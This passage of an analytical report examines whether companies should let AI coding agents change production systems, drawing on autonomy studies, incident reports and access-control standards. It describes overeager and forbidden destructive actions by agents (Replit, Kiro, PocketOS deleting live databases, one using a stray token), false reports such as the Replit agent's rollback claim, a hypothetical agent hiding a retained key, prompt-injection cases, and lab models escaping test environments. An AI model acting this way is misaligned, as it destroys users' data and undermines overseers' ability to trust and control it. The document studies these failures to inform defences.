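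Each of the three thus found a shortage of something close to what it sells. They could still be right, but a list of barriers is weak evidence of why projects stopped. A project whose manager ticks "security" may have stopped for several reasons, and might not go ahead even if the security problem were solved. The surveys also cover agents in every kind of work. Software teams had branches, tests, code review and rollback before agents arrived, so the general shortage of controls probably held them back less than it did, say, a claims department.

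Salerno and colleagues, who are university researchers, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure how agents made decisions and used data. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. More than half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil, and the sample is too small to show how common these views are. Still, the pattern fits Pellworth well. The company has good controls for changes to the invoicing code, but only a 30-day backup to protect it from a mistaken deletion.

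### Freedom that people did not grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues that people could have let agents do more. It draws on two kinds of records. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so Anthropic could see how long the agent worked and when the user stepped in. The others are 998,481 tool calls sampled from customers' own software built on Anthropic's models. They cover a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic could examine only one call at a time.

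In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to their jobs.

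The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole cause, and that users were also starting to trust the agent and try more ambitious tasks. Among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

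People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, meaning that no action needed their consent, in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Some of the rise in auto-approval may reflect the time new users take to change the default settings, which require approval for every action. Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

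Of the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That second figure was 67% for complex work and 87% for the simplest tasks. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of all actions.

The 0.8% figure is less reassuring for a whole task than for a single call. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 50 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%). But an agent that writes to customers takes such actions all day, while one that edits code on a branch may never take any, so a company can learn more from finding out which of its agents take them than from an average.

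Anthropic studied its own products and earns more when people use agents more, so it has an interest in finding that agents deserve more freedom. It also acknowledges the study's limits. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and a Claude model classified them. The classifier sometimes mistakenly recorded human involvement, so the 73% is an upper bound on that measure. But a customer's staff may have reviewed the results later, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and agents that make many calls, as coding agents do, count for more in the sample.

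The usage figures seem to describe Anthropic's customers accurately, but the overhang is harder to establish. Anthropic compares its longest turns with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and a turn is the time the agent runs. A 45-second turn may also just reflect a small request. To show an overhang, someone would have to give agents more freedom on the same work and count the failures. The results from Anthropic's staff come closest to such a test, but those users know the product unusually well, and a Claude model judged whether their tasks had succeeded.

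Auto-approval also does not give an agent full control, since at Pellworth a colleague would still have to approve the pull request. So even if the overhang is real, it mostly concerns how much freedom an agent has within a session, and Anthropic has little evidence about whether companies should have let agents merge and deploy.

### What still holds companies back

In mid-2025, agents were unreliable enough to explain why companies did not hand over control. While McKinsey was running its survey that summer, the best 80% time horizon was about 20 minutes, according to tdo, and the best-known trial had found that AI tools slowed developers down. Even a company with excellent controls had good reason to keep a person in charge of merging. It is more plausible that companies were too cautious the following winter, when agents had improved and Anthropic recorded its longest turns.

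Reliability now explains much less of the caution about work that a program can check, but it still matters for work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in the November update useful. That month the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest, on tasks from its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Research tasks like these are a poor guide to library updates, but they are closer to choosing the right repair or asking whether anyone still needs an old column.

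Since the Microsoft study, there is also much less reason to doubt that agents help developers at all. It is still reasonable to doubt the return to the company, given that only 37% of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 credited AI with any contribution to earnings. It is also reasonable to question what a handover would add, which nobody seems to have measured well.

The other two explanations now apply to different actions. At Pellworth, tests catch most faulty library updates and a rollback can undo the rest, so a manager who insisted on approving each one would probably be too cautious. With the sign-up column, a stronger model might notice the January discount, but the company would be relying on it to do so every time, and nothing could restore the prices after 30 days. VentureBeat's August figures are consistent with companies drawing this kind of line, since about a third of respondents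 at organisations with agents already let some low-risk changes through unreviewed. The larger group that expected to keep human review may lack the controls, see too little to gain, or have watched an agent do damage.

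## What goes wrong when agents act

An agent might delete the wrong file because it went beyond its instructions in order to help, misunderstood what the file was for, followed instructions that an outsider had planted in something it read, or was pursuing a goal of its own. A company needs different precautions against each cause.

### Four causes of harm

An agent takes an *overeager action* when it tries to help with a task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old settings file with the only copy of the credentials (passwords and keys) for a production system. A careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but three of the four also deleted the credentials.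 A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would not have detected that loss.

An agent can also stay within its task but misjudge what an action affects. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. Without checking the size of the data or the price, the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. Six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. Deleting Pellworth's sign-up column, as the ticket asks, would be a similar mistake.

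*Prompt injection* means trying to redirect an agent by planting instructions in material it reads. An agent that sorts Pellworth's support tickets has to read text that anyone outside the company could have written, and it may treat part of a complaint as a command. The best-documented cases come from researchers. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) cite a demonstration from June 2025 in which a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on the message. They found no record of any customer being harmed.

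Finally, a model might act on a goal that neither its maker nor its user gave it. Suppose Pellworth asks an agent to remove unused access keys. The agent keeps one it could use, because its training has left it with a tendency to preserve its own access, and leaves that key out of its report. A developer who found the key would probably take it for an oversight. All three incidents below can be explained without such a goal.

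### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent still had direct access to the production database while it worked on development. The team had not expected the preview and development versions of the application to share a database.

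Lemkin's side repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries returned no results, the agent deleted live data. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of records for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could write to the database throughout.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin said that the rollback did work, although Fortune describes the recovery as manual. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

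Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction or on someone remembering to use the planning mode.

### An outage at AWS

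In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times and Amazon explain the outage differently. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

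Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. Someone had incorrectly set up a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It also stressed that the disruption was small, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

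The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but this denial covers only AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere within Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources describe how it came about. In its reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment. An engineer with the same faulty role could have done the same, but one who knew that customers were using the service might well have looked for a smaller repair. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, so neither side is an ideal source. The most plausible reading is that an agent with too much access chose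 a destructive repair, though this doesn't settle who was to blame.

The cause is harder to identify because neither Amazon's post nor GeekWire's report includes the instructions Kiro received. If the engineers told Kiro to fix the fault in whatever way it judged best, the deletion may have been within its instructions, and the mistake was in estimating how long customers would be without the service. If they expected a small change, Kiro was overeager.

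### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across credentials that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

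To do so, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that proves a program may give commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. The agent used it to send one command to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. Railway acted on the command immediately, taking nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database.

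Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the same place, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery came within 30 minutes of Cooper becoming involved. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS's customers still spent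 the weekend doing emergency work. Crane wrote that he had alerted Railway on X within ten minutes of discovering the deletion, but that more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious.

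Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from January 2026, three months before the deletion, already describes project tokens that work only within one environment of one project, so Crane was wrong to say that no such limit existed. But it lists no way to limit a token to one kind of action, so he was right that he could not have created a token that only changed web addresses. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database. However, companies usually need custom web addresses for the live service, so Crane may have needed a token for production, and nothing in the reference suggests that such a token would have been unable to delete a volume.

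Two of the four causes seem to have combined here. The agent was overeager, because nobody had asked it to delete anything or given it that token for the task. It was probably also wrong about the effect. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it after the fact, and it may not match what led to the command. The same goes for the Replit agent's explanation that it had "panicked". The record of commands is better evidence, and at PocketOS it is enough to show that the agent was overeager.

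Crane also points out that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps without being asked. These written rules did not prevent the deletion, just as the freeze did not prevent the one at Replit.

Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours if a customer made them through its website, but not if a program made them through the API. It has since added the same delay to the API. The delay would have spared PocketOS the weekend's disruption, because people notice within minutes when a whole database disappears. It would not help with Pellworth's sign-up column, because nobody will notice that the column is missing until January.

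### Counting failures

Publicised incidents are a biased sample, since the news covers failures like a deleted database but not a broken build. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked at more ordinary work, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. A language model searched the logs for cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed findings that the logs did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes.

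In 90.5% of these, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 1,372 episodes, about one for every 15 sessions, damaged a system. Three-quarters of the damage was to the code or the task at hand, such as a broken build. Only 11 cases were hard to reverse. In some, the agent had published a release without confirmation, or rewritten a project's history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it. Nine of the 11 affected the wider project or systems outside it.

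The count of 11 severe cases is uncertain because, on a sample of 100 episodes, the model's severity rating matched the researchers' agreed rating only 64% of the time, the lowest score for any of their labels. If just 1% of the 1,361 cases rated easy to reverse were actually hard to reverse, the number of severe cases would more than double, though severe damage would still be rare in these sessions.

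Damage may have been rare because developers were watching. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended with the agent correcting its work after the developer objected, and only 3% with the agent correcting itself unprompted. The method exaggerates this contrast, because mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data. Still, Tang and colleagues have good reason to doubt that damage would stay low with less supervision, since a company that delegates control removes some of the objections that kept these episodes small.

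The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but violations of explicit instructions and false reports about the work each grew as a share of the total. Across the whole period, violations appeared in 38% of episodes and false reports in 23%. Both also occurred at Replit. They are a particular problem for delegation because a company that hands over a decision relies on the agent to respect its limits and report accurately. The researchers could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes from the log, so failures are difficult to sort by cause even with a transcript.

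Al Hasan and Biswas examined 16,586 reports that users had filed on GitHub about 13 AI coding systems, and confirmed 547 as safety failures during normal use. They rated 326 of these, about 60%, as high or critical in severity. The systems carried out destructive operations in 134 reports and circumvented access limits in 100, and 170 reports involved data loss.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Developers seldom file a public report about an annoyance they fixed in a minute, so the GitHub sample contains far more serious cases. The studies also rate severity differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a failure as high if it was severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and their critical category includes the $2,400 bill. Tang and colleagues reserved their most serious category for damage that was hard to reverse. The GitHub reports are better evidence of what can go wrong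 than of how often it does. More than 65% of the failures arose in bug fixing or setup and configuration, which is a reason for caution with those tasks, though agents may simply do a lot of them.

The Agent Incident Registry covers a wider range of agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates realised harm, where a real person or organisation suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. It lists the Replit deletion as realised harm and the Microsoft 365 Copilot email as demonstrated capability. Realised harm accounts for 184 of the records (38%).

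That percentage depends mostly on how each event became public. Realised harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records about real attacks or failures without an attacker, but in only five of the 285 that came from vulnerability reports and research demonstrations. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with realised harm would fall without agents becoming any safer.

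The registry's figures on autonomy are easy to misread for the same reason. Among generative systems that took an action, realised harm appears in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous ones. However, 23 of the 25 records for agents that needed approval came from vulnerability reports or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this difference in sources across the whole registry, the shares were 41% and 45%. They warn that some of the groups are too small to support the adjustment, so we can't tell from the registry whether approval reduces harm.

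The registry is more informative about gaps in testing. In 92 of its records there was no attacker, and in 87 of those harm actually occurred. InjecAgent, a widely used set of security tests for agents, has 1,054 cases, all of which involve planted instructions. A company that tested its agents only in this way would learn about prompt injection but not about overeager help. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how the registry presents risk, but this finding, if anything, draws attention away from attackers.

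### Tempting an agent to overreach

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios like the untidy folder to test overeager behaviour directly. Each contained a harmless request that an agent could complete without overstepping, and they recorded about 7,500 runs. They ran the same models inside different agent products, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took at least one action outside its authorised task.

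| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model overstepped in more than a quarter of runs in Claude Code and in about 1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing. The choice of product mattered more than the choice of model. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, 75% compared with 70% for Claude Code, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. In this test, asking more often did not obviously prevent the agents from finishing tasks.

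Telling an agent the limits of its task also helped. In a separate set of 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed a passage that spelled out those limits and changed nothing else. The rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. In the larger set, where the scenarios varied in several other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. The benefit of clear limits therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

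These percentages don't describe everyday work, because every task contained a temptation and the agents ran with permission checks turned off. The researchers kept a scenario only if a reckless agent would fall into more of its traps than a careful one. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the scoring program had flagged were false alarms, all from one type of scenario. The true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands is so wide that false alarms alone are unlikely to explain it.

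### Why there is no rate for production

A company deciding whether to let an agent change its live system wants to know how often such changes go wrong. To work that out, it needs the number of changes agents have made to production systems and the number that did harm, including harm nobody has noticed yet. Ten deleted databases in a year would be alarming if agents had worked on a thousand production databases, but reassuring if they had worked on ten million.

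Tang and colleagues know how many sessions they studied, but most were development work by people who chose to publish their logs, with a developer present to object. Private company projects are underrepresented. The data also leave out hidden harm, so a deletion like that of Pellworth's sign-up column would count as a success for the seven months it went unnoticed. The GitHub reports and the registry include failures from production but don't count uneventful changes, which hardly anyone reports. Qu and colleagues counted every run, but they designed the situations themselves. Anthropic's sample of tool calls comes closer to counting what agents do in practice, but it doesn't show what happened after each call.

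Combining the sources would not produce a reliable failure rate. Dividing the registry's incidents by Anthropic's tool calls, for example, would mix different products, periods and definitions of harm, and the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A company can use the studies to decide which failures to prepare for, but not to estimate how often an agent's changes will damage production.

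### Two cases from the laboratories

In their own tests, AI companies have also seen agents exceed their limits. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found that the models had not tried to conceal anything in the four cases, so the incidents look more like overeager work on an assigned task than pursuit of a separate goal.

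In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

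## What an agent can reach: identities, credentials and boundaries

Written instructions did not protect the databases at Replit and PocketOS, because the agents still had the access needed to delete data. Access control limits what an agent can reach. When a program sends a request to read a file or change a record, the service that holds the data, or a checkpoint in front of it, allows or refuses the request. If the rules forbid a deletion, the attempt fails regardless of why the agent made it.

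To decide whether to allow a request, the service has to establish who is asking, on whose behalf, for which resource and for how long the permission lasts. *Authentication* means checking the credentials that show who is asking, and *authorisation* means deciding what the holder may do. Unlike a developer at her own computer, an agent asks on someone else's behalf, so OpenAI advises security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds.

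*Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. To repair Pellworth's invoicing code, an agent has to read the ticket and the code, write to one branch and run tests on the test copy, for perhaps an afternoon. It doesn't need the production database. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because a program's developers know in advance what access it will request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need.

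### Borrowed and separate identities

The quickest way to set up a coding agent is to run it under the developer's own account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as common on developers' computers. The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, with rights chosen for its job and a recorded link to the person it works for. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent a distinct identity with tightly limited rights, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

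Suppose Pellworth's agent uses a senior developer's login, and the sign-up column disappears from the database. The log shows her name whether she typed the command or the agent issued it. If the agent had its own identity, the log would identify both the agent and the developer who authorised it. Many companies have logs that don't distinguish agents from people, judging by the title of a survey report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association: *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*.

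A borrowed login also makes the agent harder to stop. Pellworth would have to change the developer's password and end her sessions, which would lock her out when she may be the best person to repair the damage. If several agents share one key, cancelling it stops all of them, including any that customers depend on. If an agent has its own identity, Pellworth can switch it off without affecting the developer or other agents. In the same survey, 49% of organisations said they contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, 42% by shutting down the environment it runs in, and 33% by changing its access rules in real time.

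The damage from an error depends on the access rights of the login the agent uses. Pellworth's senior developer can delete columns in production because she is sometimes on call at night. An agent that runs under her login can delete them at any hour and in any task. If the agent had its own identity, with write access to a single branch, the database would reject the deletion even though the ticket specifies it. The ticket would still be wrong, but a person would have to delete the column and might first ask who uses it.

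A separate identity doesn't limit damage by itself, however. The PocketOS token was separate from its owner's login, yet it gave access to the whole account. Pellworth could register its agent under its own name and then, to save time, give it all the developer's rights. The log would be clearer and the agent easier to stop, but the agent could still delete the column. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. That figure reflects opinions, not a count of permissions, and the survey has links to Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents.

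### Passing authority from agent to agent

In many coding systems, one agent plans the work and hands parts of it to others. The developer authorises the planner, which then authorises a coding agent that the developer may never deal with directly. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. The program receives a token that lists its permitted uses. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that this is awkward for chains of agents because each step needs another token nested inside the last, and a token's contents can't change once the service has issued it.

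The two researchers, who work at Huawei, propose a live record of who has authorised whom, which the system consults at every request. An agent may use a right on a resource only if three conditions hold:

- some person has that right on that resource;
- an unbroken chain of valid authorisations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the resource belongs.

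Their coding example begins with a developer, Alice, who may read a project's design document and commit code to its repository. She authorises an agent called Planner until one second before midnight. Planner then authorises DocReader to read documents and Copilot to write to the repository. The last three rows of the table are additions to the example and show rights that Alice might reasonably withhold or restrict.

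| Right | Alice | Planner | DocReader | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the design document | Yes | Until midnight | Until midnight | No |
| Commit code to the project | Yes | Until midnight | No | Until midnight |
| Authorise another agent | Yes | Yes, for one further step | No | No |
| Commit code to other projects | Yes | No | No | No |
| Change the production database | Yes | No | No | No |

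Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the design document to push the repository's contents to production. DocReader may try to follow it, but has no right to access the repository, so the attempt fails. If every agent had passed on all its rights, DocReader would hold every right in Alice's column, and an attacker would only have to manipulate the agent that reads outside material. The chain also makes access easy to withdraw. If Alice cancels Planner's authorisation, DocReader and Copilot lose their access at the next check, unless another valid chain leads to them.

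Ibrahim and Li describe several limits that a person can place on an authorisation. It can cover only certain resources, expire at a set time, apply only under stated conditions such as a region, or require several people's consent. The person can also limit how many times agents may pass it on, and a limit of zero means they may not pass it on at all.

The paper proves that every agent whose request the system approves meets the three conditions, so no agent can gain access that can't be traced to a person who has it. The proof doesn't establish that Copilot has fewer rights than Planner, because the system permits full delegation, in which an agent acts for someone without constraints. A chain made up entirely of full delegations would satisfy the theorem. The narrowing of rights in the table depends on whoever writes the rules, and Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that what counts as a smaller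 set of rights differs from field to field.

Narrow rights also don't prevent one agent from misleading another. DocReader could repeat the planted instruction in its summary, and Planner could then ask Copilot to make the change, which Copilot is allowed to make. The attacker would have to get past more agents, but the harmful commit would be authorised.

The checks take little time. Ibrahim and Li tested their system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations. In the largest Google Drive case, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without the agent rules. At that speed, the checks for a task of 50 tool calls would take about a third of a second in total. Some checks were much slower, and the mean time more than doubled in the largest cases. The tests didn't cover the work of writing the rules and keeping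 them correct, which is probably the larger burden for a company like Pellworth.

### Checkpoints, sandboxes and tokens

All of this assumes that requests pass through a checkpoint the agent can't avoid. The checkpoint has to be separate software that the agent can't alter, either at the service or between the service and the agent. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, for example, combines controls on a running agent with optional monitoring in hardware, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026).

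A checkpoint of this kind stops forbidden actions whether the cause is overeagerness, error or prompt injection. But somebody has to write a rule for each tool and revise it when the tool or the work changes. Rules that are too strict block legitimate work, and people under pressure tend to respond by granting broad exceptions. A checkpoint also fails if the agent can bypass it. For example, an agent that finds a powerful token in a stray file can send its command straight to the service, which will accept it unless the service runs the same check.

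A *sandbox* makes stray tokens harder for an agent to find, because the agent can reach only the files and network addresses that the company has made available. It is a closed environment for running commands, often a container on the developer's computer or in the cloud. If the agent deletes something by mistake, only a disposable copy is lost, and an agent that has read a planted instruction has few places to send data. The company has to supply the libraries, test data and network connections each task needs, and every connection is a possible way out. The protection also depends heavily on correct setup. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration left models connected to the internet. Nor does a sandbox stop an agent from using credentials that the company puts inside it.

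For that reason, the credentials inside should work only on the test system. If the agent repairing Pellworth's invoicing code has a password only for the test database, a command it sends to production by mistake will fail. This would have prevented the loss at Replit. Pellworth would have to maintain two sets of accounts and a test copy that resembles the real system closely enough for the tests to be useful. It would also have to fill that copy with invented or carefully disguised salons, since real customer data would bring back part of the risk. Separation offers no protection once an agent's job is to change production, so the protection then has to come from limiting the agent's rights.

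Short-lived tokens limit how long a credential can be used. Most tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, and NIST warns that developers often leave tokens and keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If a token expires after 15 minutes, a thief or an agent that finds it the next day cannot use it. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a secret key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The company needs a system that issues and renews tokens automatically, and if renewal fails, a long task stops halfway through. Expiry does not stop an agent that misuses a valid token immediately, as the one at PocketOS did.

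Managing an agent's credentials can take more time than a small handover saves. In a survey reported by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% of organisations said authentication and credentials for a typical agent take between one and ten days of engineering work. Another 32% didn't know how long they take. Pellworth could save at most three hours and twenty minutes a week on library updates, so it would need between two and a half weeks and nearly six months to recover that time, counting eight-hour days. Much of the work is reusable, though, so a second agent should require less.

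### What companies have in place

Managers tend to think their agents' access is tighter than it is. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates and the security vendor Cequence Security surveyed 202 IT and security leaders. According to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*, 94% were confident that their agents did not have too much access, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

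Trials can also leave agents with access after they end. In the same study, respondents had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that many of these pilots had received production access and credentials that nobody fully removed afterwards. About 47% of organisations could not reliably list all the agents they had deployed. A company can therefore decide against delegating control and still have an unused agent account that can change its live system. Credentials that expire by default would remove much of this risk, even if everyone forgot the account.

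VentureBeat's August 2026 survey suggests that many companies enforce permissions without giving each agent its own credentials. VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain* reports that 65% enforce permissions, and its *Agentic security* reports that agents share credentials in nearly two-thirds of fleets. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least a quarter of the companies enforce permissions while letting agents share credentials. Their rules may well block forbidden actions, but they can't treat two agents differently if both use the same credentials. Only 18% isolated their high-risk agents, and 8% both isolated agents and enforced permissions.

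An earlier round, in July, looked at whether shared credentials go together with incidents. It covered 107 enterprises, according to AInauten's *The agent security gap*. VentureBeat's own account, also called *The agent security gap*, reports an incident or near-miss within the past year at 47 of the 74 organisations (63.5%) where any agents shared credentials, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity with limited rights.

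VentureBeat treats the 23-point gap as significant, though not as proof of cause. Even calling it significant is generous, because the smaller group has only 22 organisations and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 46 points. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how many agents they run. A company with two agents can easily give each its own identity, and has fewer chances of an incident than a company with two hundred. The benefits for logs and revocation are a stronger argument for separate identities, because they don't depend on a survey.

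### Standards in progress

Companies that want to follow an official standard for agent identity will have to wait. NIST took comments on its concept paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The concept paper proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. One of the project's three possible uses is developing and deploying software, including how to handle permissions in automated pipelines. The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on systems built in NIST's laboratories.

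In November the demonstration was still at the planning stage. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further ones on a rolling basis. (The page now calls agents "SI agents", for super intelligence, so the project appears under two names.) NIST has also begun a series of posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. NIST's guidance on protecting tokens, which it finalised on 15 September (NIST, 2026), is more immediately useful. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, and that NIST wrote it with CISA for federal agencies and their cloud providers.

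The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that agent identification came up at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in sessions on OAuth, the identity of running programs and tracing delegation. Flanagan found much of the discussion familiar because the standards community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades. She also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for, since a detailed record of what an agent does is also a record of what its user does.

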